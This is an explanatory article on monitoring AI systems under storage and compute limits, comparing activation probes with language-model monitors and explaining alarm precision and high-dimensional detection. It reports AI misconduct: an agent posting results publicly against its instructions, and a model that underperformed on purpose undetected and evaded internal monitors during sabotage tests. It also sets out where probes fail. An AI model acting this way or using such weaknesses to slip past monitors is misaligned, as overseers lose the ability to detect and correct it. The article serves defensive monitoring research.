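# Monitoring AI system internals and logs under bandwidth and compute constraints

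## What is being monitored, and why can it not all be kept and read?

Monitoring an AI system means checking it for behaviour that its developer or operator wants to catch, either while the system runs or afterwards from its records. The behaviour might be a user seeking help with a crime, or an AI agent taking a step that nobody authorised. A monitor can examine logs or internal data. Logs are the stored record of a language model's inputs and outputs, and of what its tools did in response. Internal data are the numbers the model computes while producing each piece of output. A busy service produces more of both than its operator can keep and examine closely, and the internal data can be several hundred thousand times larger than the text. Most research is therefore about how much a monitor can still detect from a small part of the material, from a compressed copy, or from a very quick check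 of all of it.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, short chunks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models are a convenient example because Meta published their dimensions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters of English per token.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list up through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, describe the revision as a sum:

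h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + Attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

Here h(t, l) is the list for the token at position t after layer l. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP term comes from a multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer that does further processing at that position. Each layer adds these two terms to the list from the layer below, so h(t, l) is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the top layer, the model uses the list at the last position to pick the next token, appends that token to the text, and starts again.

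An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 80 layers, each activation has 8,192 entries. For a text of T tokens, the activations at one layer form a table with T rows and 8,192 columns, and all the layers together produce T × 80 × 8,192 numbers. The entries have no labels, so telling whether an activation reflects harmful intent requires a probe, a small classifier that learns the pattern from example activations.

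The model has to compute all of this anyway to produce its output, so *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) counts the activations as requiring no extra compute. Its probes use the table from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. But an inference server normally overwrites an activation soon after the next layer has used it, so a monitor must either read it before then or use extra resources to save it elsewhere.

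### What an agent's log contains

A chatbot's log is mostly a conversation. An agent's log is messier because an agent works in a loop, in which the model proposes an action, a tool such as a web browser or a command line carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that this loop can run from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents running alongside.

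Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR and elsewhere have tried to standardise how people work with such records. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record generated by the use of an AI system. This includes the model's inputs, its outputs (including any reasoning text and tool calls), the environment's responses, and metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, adds context about which agent did what in which state, and permission information, meaning what the agent had authority to do. Permission information is important for safety because, without it, a reviewer may see that an agent deleted a file but be unable to tell whether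 it was allowed to.

The reasoning text deserves special attention because, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, it often shows intent before any action does. It also adds to the amount of data that must be stored.

Logs are small compared with activations, but they can grow quickly. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, a reference page for the institute's Inspect evaluation software, lists what one call to a model leaves in a log: the model's name, the list of input messages, the available tools, the settings, the output, any retries and errors, and the time of completion. Each new call typically sends the model the whole conversation so far, so a log that stores every call in full stores the opening message as many times as there are calls. If a run has 1,000 steps and each step adds 500 tokens, the run contains 500,000 distinct tokens, or about 2 MB of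 text. The log would contain 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000), or about 250 million tokens, which is close to 1 GB.

UK AISI's *Log Files* mentions files of multiple gigabytes and storage that grows with the square of the run's length. Removing repeated messages and switching to a better compression format shrank typical agent logs about tenfold, and the logs of longer runs by much more. Even so, to save storage, Inspect by default keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail.

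### What counts as an event

An event is the behaviour a monitor is meant to find, and someone must define it before measuring how well the monitor works. Wang, Wei and colleagues study malicious prompts, where the event is the user's request. McKenzie and colleagues study a broader category, high-stakes interactions, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. A person asking a chatbot for medical advice can qualify, even if nobody is misbehaving.

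Unauthorised actions by agents are harder to identify. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work by itself for hours, days or even weeks. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them to a public GitHub repository. A reviewer with the full log can see the violation at once, but the submission alone looks like an ordinary contribution to a public project. OpenAI also observed a run in which each step could look acceptable but the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. A monitor that scores actions individually will miss this kind of event even if it scores each one correctly.

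Dubois and colleagues separate signals in a single message, signals in a whole transcript, and signals that only show up across many transcripts. An event that fits in one message takes only a few hundred tokens to store, but an event spread over days can be detected only if someone has kept the logs from those days.

### The bandwidth limit

The bandwidth limit is a cap on how much data an operator can move or store for monitoring. Activations reach this cap almost immediately. One activation in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 contains 8,192 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, a common precision for running models, it takes about 16 KB. Storing one activation from each of the model's 80 layers takes 1.3 MB per token. A run of 100,000 tokens, which fits within the model's context window of 128,000, therefore produces 131 GB.

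The text of the same run, at 3.94 characters per token, comes to about 0.4 MB. The activations are some 330,000 times larger.

| Llama 3 model | Layers | Numbers per activation | One token, one layer | One token, all layers | 100,000 tokens, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 8 KB | 0.26 MB | 26 GB |
| 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 16 KB | 1.3 MB | 131 GB |
| 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 33 KB | 4.1 MB | 413 GB |

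These figures assume one reading point per layer. Researchers often want the attention and MLP terms separately too, which adds to the total. A run of 100,000 tokens is also no longer long. Dubois and colleagues, in their worked example, gave an agent up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a cybersecurity challenge. At the 70B model's dimensions, an attempt that used the full allowance would generate 3.3 TB of activations.

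A public service with 10 million conversations a day, averaging 1,000 tokens each, on a model of the same size would produce 13 PB of activations a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The storage system that Meta built for training Llama 3 held 240 PB across 7,500 servers, and the service would fill it in 18 days. Speed would be less of a problem, because the data would arrive at about 150 GB per second on average and Meta's system could sustain 2 TB per second. Keeping one layer instead of eighty would extend the 18 days to four years. How many activations a service can store therefore depends on its budget, but almost no one could store all of them for any length of time. The text of the conversations comes to about 39 GB a day, which fits on a memory stick.

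Getting the data to a disk is another obstacle. The model computes its activations on a graphics processor or similar chip, which can read its own memory far faster than it can send data elsewhere. *PlaneZip* (2026), a study of compressing activations during training, reports that one older graphics card has a bandwidth of 616 GB per second to its own memory but only 12 GB per second over the link to the rest of the computer. A monitor running on that card would therefore have roughly fifty times the bandwidth of one that receives the data over the link.

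### The compute limit, and how the two limits interact

The compute limit caps the processing that monitoring may use and is often stated as a share of what the monitored model itself uses. The natural way to examine a log is to have another language model, called a text monitor, read it and give a verdict. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a text monitor as large as the monitored model needs about as much arithmetic to read everything once as the original run did. If the monitored model has 70 billion parameters and the operator caps monitoring at 1% of inference compute, a monitor of the same size can read one conversation in a hundred. A monitor with 0.7 billion parameters can read all of them, but presumably with much less understanding.

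Simple text searches take almost no compute, but Dubois and colleagues show why they are seldom enough. They suspected that a model was doing unexpectedly badly at the cybersecurity challenges because it was refusing to carry out some steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" turned up a few refusals, but when the researchers read transcripts themselves, they found others that used none of the keywords. They considered it impractical to read every transcript in a large collection.

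Using less bandwidth often means using more compute, and vice versa. People who train sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary, face this tradeoff because they need activations for billions of tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of such autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, stored the activations on disk. At 4 bytes per number, 8 billion tokens took about 100 TiB for one reading point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, and about 17 PiB for all reading points and layers in that model and a smaller one. (TiB and PiB are slightly larger than TB and PB.) Training a single autoencoder then required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. *Llama Scope* (2024) instead generated activations during training and discarded them after use, because it estimated that one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model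 produces 8 KB of activation per token, 4,096 times the 2 bytes needed for the text.

Whether to store activations or recompute them depends on how often they will be reused. *Gemma Scope* calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a more recent software library for a related kind of network, supports both methods and finds stored activations far more efficient when training goes over them several times. Monitoring involves much less reuse, because most monitored traffic is harmless and nobody will need it again. If storing a run's activations costs a tenth as much as recomputing them, storage saves money only when someone will return to more than one run in ten, which seems very unlikely for ordinary traffic. It is usually cheaper to keep the text and, in the rare case that needs a closer look,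 run it through the model again, which is called replay. But replay uses some of the compute budget, and it happens too late to stop what the model did in the original run.

Compression can help an operator who is short of disk space much more than one who is short of processing time. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, cut stored activations from 32 bits per number to 4, which made the files nearly eight times smaller. The software still had to unpack them, and training on them ran at most 1.09 times faster.

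### How often an alarm is right

A monitor typically gives each case a score and flags the case if the score passes a threshold. Recall is the share of real events that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither figure means much without the other.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a monitor's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is popular, but it can overstate how well a monitor works when few false positives are allowed. The probe design that McKenzie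 and colleagues chose averaged above 0.95 on their development data. Yet when they fixed the false positive rate at 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%.

Even a 1% false positive rate is far too generous for rare events. What an operator feels from day to day is precision, the share of alarms that are real, and precision depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are events. Writing r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate:

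precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If 100 of the 10 million daily conversations in the earlier example are events, a good monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate finds 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 conversations, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision is 90 out of about 10,090, or 0.9%.

Better recall barely helps here, because a monitor that caught all 100 events would still raise 10,000 false alarms. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, lifts precision to about 8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 111,000 harmless conversations.

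A rate that low is also hard to confirm. By a standard statistical rule, a tester who sees no false alarms in n harmless cases can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, so confirming this rate would take about 330,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. The largest test set that McKenzie and colleagues used had 2,984 cases, half of them harmless, so a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise only one or two false alarms on it. Splitting a test set evenly between events and harmless cases is sensible for comparing monitors, but it makes precision look much higher than it would be in use. For a monitor with 43% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about 98% of alarms on a balanced test set are real, but in the service above it would raise 43 true alarms and 100,000 false ones.

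The alarms are still quite good for deciding which conversations deserve a second, more careful check. The monitor with 90% recall narrows 10 million conversations to about 10,000 and raises the odds that a given one is an event from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. The operator could hardly justify blocking 10,000 innocent users a day on such evidence, and having people review every alarm at five minutes each would take more than a hundred full-time reviewers. McKenzie and colleagues similarly distinguish a false positive that only triggers further analysis, which uses some compute, from one that affects a user directly, which does much more harm.

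An operator can store and process less data in three ways. Reading in place means scoring activations on the chip where the model computes them and keeping only the score. At 2 bytes per token, this reduces the 131 GB run to 200 KB, which is smaller than the run's text. Compression means storing a shorter version of an activation or a log, which may lose evidence of some events. Selective examination means running the checks that need the most compute on only some cases, which are either sampled at random or flagged by a monitor that needs less compute. The slower checks and the monitor that flags cases for them are together called a cascade.

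## What can a small classifier learn from activations, and at what cost?

A classifier that scores activations on the chip where the model computes them must be small enough to run on every token. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a probe takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 140 billion for the model itself. How well a probe works depends mostly on its training examples. Researchers disagree about whether the usual examples teach a probe to detect harm or only the typical wording of harmful requests.

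### From labelled texts to an alarm

If h is an activation with d entries, a linear probe has d weights w and a constant b, and computes the score

s = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A logistic function then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, while scores of 3 and −3 give about 0.95 and 0.05.

To find the weights, a developer needs texts that people or another language model have labelled as events (y = 1) or as harmless (y = 0). The developer runs each text through the monitored model once and saves the activations from one layer. A text has many tokens, so the simplest probe averages the activations over the whole text before scoring. Logistic regression then looks for the w and b that minimise

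L = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

over the n training texts. This loss is large when an event gets a p near 0 or a harmless text gets a p near 1. Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them:

w ← w + η × (1/n) Σ (y − p) h

Here η is a small step size. An event with p = 0.1 adds nine-tenths of its activation to the sum, while an event with p = 0.99 adds only a hundredth. A harmless text with a high p subtracts most of its activation. The examples the probe still gets wrong therefore have the most influence on the weights. Training the probe does not change the monitored model.

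Training uses the same activations repeatedly, so storing them makes more sense than storing activations from ordinary traffic. McKenzie and colleagues allowed up to 200 passes. They kept 414 GB of datasets and cached activations in online storage for less than $10 a month.

The developer also has to choose a layer, usually by cross-validation. This means splitting the training texts into parts, training the classifier on all but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating until each part has been used for testing. McKenzie and colleagues did this with five parts for Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then declined slowly. They used layer 31 because an earlier run of the same experiment had favoured it, but the difference between the two layers hardly matters.

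The last choice is the threshold. If an operator can tolerate a false positive rate of 1% and has 2,000 harmless texts that were not used in training, the threshold should be the score that only 20 of them exceed. With only 50 such texts, setting the threshold becomes guesswork, because a single false alarm is already a rate of 2%.

### What scoring costs

Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a probe on an activation with 8,192 entries takes 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token. McKenzie and colleagues estimate 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.6 × 10¹⁰ for a text monitor with 8 billion parameters. The text monitor therefore takes about a million times as many operations as the probe.

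That ratio is a slightly misleading guide to savings. An 8-billion-parameter monitor that reads everything a 70-billion-parameter model handles adds about 11% to the model's own compute, so replacing it with a probe saves at most that 11%. The example service from earlier handles 10 million conversations a day of 1,000 tokens each. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the model would keep about 41 chips busy and the text monitor about five. The probe would need less than half a second of one chip's time per day.

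Some operators would pay for five more chips. But if monitoring were capped at 1% of inference compute, the text monitor could process only about one conversation in eleven, while the probe could process all of them. The same cap would leave room for about 85,000 probes. Few operators would want that many, because false alarms add up. If 100 probes each flagged a different 0.1% of harmless conversations, together they would flag 10% of them.

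Long runs widen the gap. A text monitor has to relate each token to the ones before it, and this part of the work grows with the square of the text's length. The formula that McKenzie and colleagues give for the 8-billion-parameter model, for a text of S tokens, is

1.6 × 10¹⁰ × S + 262,144 × S²

They ignore the second term because none of their texts exceeded 4,000 tokens. For a 100,000-token agent log, that term is larger than the first, and reading the log in one go takes about 2.6 times as many operations per token as reading a short text. A linear probe still takes 16,384 operations per token.

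All of this assumes that the model has already computed the activations for the same conversation in the same format. A text monitor could sometimes reuse earlier computation too. An operator could keep the model's intermediate results, append a question such as whether the conversation is high-stakes, and have the model process only the question. With a 50-token question after a 1,000-token conversation, this would cut the computation needed to use a 70-billion-parameter model as its own monitor by about 95%. McKenzie and colleagues mention the idea but did not test whether it would make the answers worse.

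The operation counts also leave out the work of developing the probes. Training one probe took up to two hours on a single graphics processor, and the whole project, including failed experiments, cost about $7,000 in computing. Developers must repeat some of this work for each new model or layer, because a probe fits only one layer of one model. Its 8,192 weights can't be applied to a model whose activations have 5,120 entries, whereas a text monitor can read logs from any model.

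### A test on high-stakes conversations

The high-stakes study is a good test of what such a probe can do, because McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on one kind of text and tested them on quite different kinds. They used GPT-4o to generate about 8,000 short training texts. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, about the same subject and the same sort of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and another teacher's class loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, varying the length, tone, style and language. The researchers instructed it to keep the two messages in each pair as similar as possible.

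Early versions relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers removed the texts in which such words were most prominent. They also had GPT-4o rate the stakes of every text from 1 to 10 and discarded the middling and uncertain ones. A classifier that only counted words got 88.9% of the training data right, which shows that word choice alone often revealed the label.

The researchers tested on six existing datasets: conversations that include harmful requests, exchanges involving software tools, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these as well, and the researchers again dropped the ambiguous cases. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the labels. Real traffic contains many ambiguous conversations, so a monitor would probably do worse on it than on these tests.

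They compared six ways of getting one score for a whole text. In the table, s_t is the linear score of token t.

| Probe | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all s_t |
| Last token | s_t of the final token |
| Max | Largest s_t |
| Max of rolling means | Largest average over any 40 consecutive tokens |
| Softmax | Weighted average of s_t, with weights proportional to e^(s_t / 5) |
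| Attention | Weighted average of s_t, with weights that depend on a second set of learned numbers |

The attention, softmax and mean probes did best and performed about equally well, while the last-token probe was consistently poor. The researchers think this is because stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Averaging could be the wrong choice for an event confined to a few tokens of a very long text.

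The attention probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six test collections. The paper gives two conflicting sets of averages for the text monitors. In one, Llama-3.1-8B, simply prompted to classify the conversation, scores 0.877 and Llama-3.3-70B scores 0.929, so the probe beats the smaller monitor and nearly matches the larger one. In the other, they score 0.916 and 0.970, so the probe ties with the smaller monitor and clearly trails the larger one. Both sets fit the researchers' overall finding that probes perform about as well as medium-sized text monitors. At a 1% false positive rate, the prompted 8-billion-parameter monitor outperformed the probe.

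The researchers also fine-tuned some text monitors by training the whole language model further on the same synthetic texts. The probe beat the fine-tuned monitors with 1 billion parameters and one with 12 billion, but a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B tended to beat the probe. Results for the larger fine-tuned monitors varied a lot between training runs. Having text monitors reason before answering raised the AUROC of a prompted 12-billion-parameter monitor from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered that of the 70-billion-parameter one from 0.970 to 0.928.

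There are some large differences between collections that the averages don't show. The researchers kept two of the six collections out of development. On the provocative prompts, the probes beat every monitor except Llama-3.3-70B, but human reviewers also agreed least with the labels on this collection. On the mental health posts, the probes did worse than almost every text monitor, and the researchers do not know why. An operator whose users resembled the people who wrote those posts could not have predicted this from the other collections.

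Examples from an operator's own traffic can fix some of this. Adding 32 of them noticeably improved the probes, and with more the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. However, no text monitor was fine-tuned on the same examples, so the result does not show that probes make better use of them than text monitors would.

### Probes and text monitors on the same transcripts

A more recent comparison is less favourable to probes on accuracy and equally favourable on compute. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested how well probes and text monitors detect harmful responses from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. All the prompts were attempts to get round the model's refusals. Four probes read the activations at layer 48. One text monitor was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same 20,000 labelled responses used to train the probes. The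 other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety monitor with 4 billion parameters.

A monitor's marginal compute is the number of operations it adds. For a text of L tokens and activations with H entries, a last-token probe adds 2H operations, a mean probe LH + 2H, a rolling probe 2LH + 2L and an attention probe 4LH + 5L. A text monitor with P parameters adds 2PL. The mean probe needs fewer operations than the rolling probe because it sums the activations first and applies its weights only once.

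| Monitor | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Added operations per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 2.3 × 10⁶ |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% | 1.0 × 10⁴ |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 4.5 × 10⁶ |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5% | 3.9% | 9.1 × 10⁶ |
| Fine-tuned text monitor (7B) | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 7.0 × 10¹² |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% | 3.4 × 10¹² |

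The gap between probes and text monitors looks much larger in false alarms than in AUROC, where it seems unimportant. The rolling probe and the fine-tuned text monitor both caught 92.8% of harmful responses, but on the 483 safe responses in the test, the probe raised 33 false alarms and the text monitor raised one. At those rates, on the service with 10 million conversations a day, the probe would raise about 680,000 false alarms a day and the text monitor about 20,000.

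Those rates are rough because Guan and colleagues had only 51 safe responses for setting the thresholds. They aimed for 1% false positives at every threshold in the table, but the actual rates ranged from 0.2% to 6.8%. The count of one false alarm could easily have been three or four. Even so, both text monitors were clearly more accurate on complete responses, whether measured by AUROC or by false alarms.

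The probes compared better with the text monitors when responses were classified as the model wrote them. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% of harmful responses and raised false alarms on 5.8% of safe ones, while the rolling probe caught 91.3% and raised false alarms on only 1.7%. Qwen3Guard typically flagged a response 3% of the way through, compared with 14% for the rolling probe. The fine-tuned text monitor caught only 57.5% of harmful responses and raised false alarms on 16.3% of safe ones, so a monitor that works well on finished text may work poorly on partial text.

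Qwen3Guard added roughly 12% to the 32-billion-parameter model's computation, about 760,000 times as many operations as the rolling probe added. The probe's advantage depends on reading activations that the model has just computed. When Guan and colleagues replayed other models' responses through Qwen2.5-32B to get activations, the extra pass took more compute than running either text monitor, and the probes were mostly less accurate than the text monitors.

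### Harm or wording?

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of training texts. If all the harmful examples are short questions beginning "How to" and all the harmless ones are longer instructions, the probe can separate them perfectly without using any information about harm. Wang and colleagues argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes usually rely on differences like these.

Researchers trained classifiers on activations from the last token of a prompt, mostly at the final layer, using one collection of malicious prompts and one of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-back prompts from the same two collections, but fell sharply on malicious prompts from other collections. A classifier for Llama-3.1-70B, trained on one set of forbidden questions, flagged only 0.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, a well-known test set. The highest accuracy they reported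 on malicious prompts from a new collection, for any model or layer, was 46.7%. Using activations from the first or middle layer instead made little difference.

A badly placed threshold is unlikely to explain this. The same Llama probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in an unfamiliar collection, about ten times the share of HarmBench prompts it flagged. If the probe had scored all unfamiliar prompts too low but kept them in the right order, it would not have flagged harmless prompts more often than malicious ones. Its scores are in the wrong order, so moving the threshold would probably not help much.

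Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts while keeping their structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model and the collections. After GPT-4o reworded the same prompts, the probes flagged at most 17%. They also flagged 40% to 80% of ordinary questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

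Some substitutions were odd because the instructions were to use words that sound like the originals, with "lauder clothes" given as a replacement for laundering money. A model might reasonably treat such a phrase as a misspelling of the original. But this cannot explain the false alarms on ordinary questions or the probes' failure on unfamiliar malicious prompts.

Wang and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that their probes rely on surface patterns. Their evidence is that a classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. But the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, where wording alone is enough to succeed, and a probe could also succeed there by other means. When McKenzie and colleagues ran a similar comparison on unfamiliar texts, their probe far outperformed the word-based classifier. Their probes also kept their accuracy when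 the training and test texts were in different languages, which would be hard to explain if they only matched words.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One used a single malicious dataset and a single harmless one that differed in many ways besides harm. The other used matched pairs, four languages, and probes that draw on every token, and its last-token probe did poorly. Matched pairs did not fully stop its probes from reacting to particular words. The attention probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious situation.

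Strong results on familiar data cannot settle the dispute. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained six-layer networks, each with 12.6 million parameters, on last-token activations from Llama-3.1-8B. On three safety collections, the networks reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% (F1 combines precision and recall into one figure). These scores are competitive with published results for text monitors hundreds of times larger. Each network needs only about 25 million operations per prompt, about as many as a linear probe uses on 1,500 tokens of a 70-billion-parameter model. But Khatri and colleagues tested each network on held-back texts from the same collection as its training data, and the probes in *False Sense of Security* also looked excellent on that kind of test. They also conclude that harmful and harmless prompts are linearly separable inside the model,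 which a six-layer non-linear network cannot demonstrate.

The probes in Guan and colleagues' comparison reached AUROCs above 0.96 on transcripts from a different source than the training data. This is encouraging, but many safe responses to harmful requests are presumably refusals, which have distinctive wording, so the probes may partly be detecting refusals.

The models do seem to have the information a probe needs. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% correctly, including prompts from the collections on which the probes had failed. To get a probe to use that information, a developer should train it on harmful and harmless texts that are otherwise similar, and test it on collections not used in training.

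### When to use a language model instead

For most classification tasks, a language model that reads the text is a better default than a probe, and some researchers who build probes agree. The language model was more accurate in both direct comparisons, it needs no labelled examples, and an operator can change what it looks for by editing its instructions. Neither comparison used a current frontier model to read the text, so an operator with a larger budget could probably get higher accuracy.

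A probe uses little compute, so it can check every token of every conversation under a compute cap that would restrict a text monitor to a small sample. It can then pass suspicious cases to a slower check.

A probe can also help when a model has relevant knowledge that is hard to bring out with a prompt, because the probe learns the task from training examples instead of instructions. McKenzie and colleagues tried four prompt wordings and found that the choice could greatly affect the smaller text monitors. Probes sometimes also measure confidence better, because a language model may classify a text correctly but be unable to state how sure it is. The high-stakes study offers little support for this, since its probes consistently underestimated the stakes and most of its text monitors were badly calibrated too.

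The exception with the highest stakes is behaviour a model might conceal, such as deception or awareness of being tested. A text monitor can judge only what the model has written, and reasoning text may be becoming a less reliable guide to models' intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model released in September 2026, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

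Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. The company still uses text monitors and now runs them on all of Astra's external use of tools, which it says takes significant compute. But it concludes that developers need ways of checking a model that go beyond its reasoning text.

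Probes on activations could help monitor a model that doesn't write down its reasoning, because the model has to compute activations either way. The evidence that they can do this is still thin. In a small test, Guan and colleagues tried to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model was about to give a harmful answer. Text monitors that saw only the prompt did no better than chance. The best probe on activations from the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.696, and a text monitor that read the same reasoning reached 0.672. On prompts that had led to both safe and harmful answers, the text monitors were better than the probes at telling the two apart.

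The gain therefore came from access to the reasoning, which a text monitor could use equally well. The experiment also replayed the written reasoning through a different model, so the probes had no access to anything the original model had left unwritten. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states are visible only in activations, and they warn against relying on a single probe for critical safety decisions. Adaptive pressure can also weaken probes.

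Training examples are also harder to find when the behaviour is concealed. A probe for deliberate underperformance needs activations from runs in which the model underperformed on purpose. Developers can get these by instructing a model to do badly, as OpenAI did in its tests, but the activations may be quite different when a model deliberately does badly without being told to.

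## How do thousands of dimensions affect detection?

An operator without examples of an event can still collect harmless activations and flag new ones that look unusual by comparison. This method, called unsupervised anomaly detection, would be the natural tool for detecting behaviour that a model conceals. But an activation has thousands of entries, or dimensions, and most ways of measuring how unusual something is work badly with that many, although a probe with the right weights works well.

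### With and without the right direction

In an idealised example, a harmless activation has 4,096 entries, as many as in an activation of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and each entry independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An event shifts the activation by 5 standard deviations in one direction. If the shift affects every entry equally, each moves by only 5/64, or about 0.08, which is too little to notice in a single entry.

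A probe that uses the right direction multiplies each entry by 1/64, with the appropriate sign, and adds up the results. The squares of the weights sum to 1, so harmless scores still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while event scores average 5. A threshold of 2.5 gives 99.4% recall and a false positive rate of 0.6%, and these rates would be the same with any number of entries.

Having thousands of dimensions even helps detection, because two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64, so the angle is usually within a degree or two of 90. If a harmless change of subject also shifted the activation by 5 standard deviations in an unrelated direction, it would typically move the probe's score by only about 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 3 or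 4 in two dimensions.

An operator who doesn't know the direction can measure how far the activation is from the harmless average, which is 0 here. The squared length, the sum of the squared entries, averages 4,096 for harmless activations, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096) = 90.5. The event raises this average by 5² = 25, or 0.28 standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 1%, flagging the activations with the largest squared lengths would catch about 2% of events, compared with 1% for flagging at random.

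For a shift of δ in d dimensions, the squared length moves by

δ² / √(2d)

standard deviations. In ten dimensions, the same event would stand out by 5.6 standard deviations. In 4,096, the shift itself would have to be about 21 standard deviations long to stand out by 5. Guessing a direction is no better, since a random one picks up only about 0.08 of the original shift of 5.

### Why everything is about equally far away

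Comparing a new activation with individual harmless ones doesn't solve the problem. A nearest-neighbour detector stores harmless activations and flags a new one if even the closest stored example is far away. In the idealised example, the distance between two harmless activations averages 90.5, with a standard deviation of 1. If the detector stores a million activations, the closest to a new harmless one is about 86 away and the farthest is about 95 away. An event's average distance to the stored examples is 90.65, compared with 90.51 for a harmless activation.

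All distances tend to become almost equal as the number of dimensions grows, which Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) call distance concentration. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved that the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1 if the variance of the distance becomes negligible relative to its squared mean as dimensions are added. In their simulations with a million random points, the ratio was about 10 million in one dimension, roughly 10 in ten dimensions, and 4 in twenty.

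High-dimensional data also tend to contain hubs, which *Measuring Concentration of Distances* describes as points that are nearest neighbours to others unusually often. A nearest-neighbour detector can therefore depend heavily on a few stored examples. If one of those hubs is a harmful event that someone mislabelled as harmless, the detector may classify similar events as normal.

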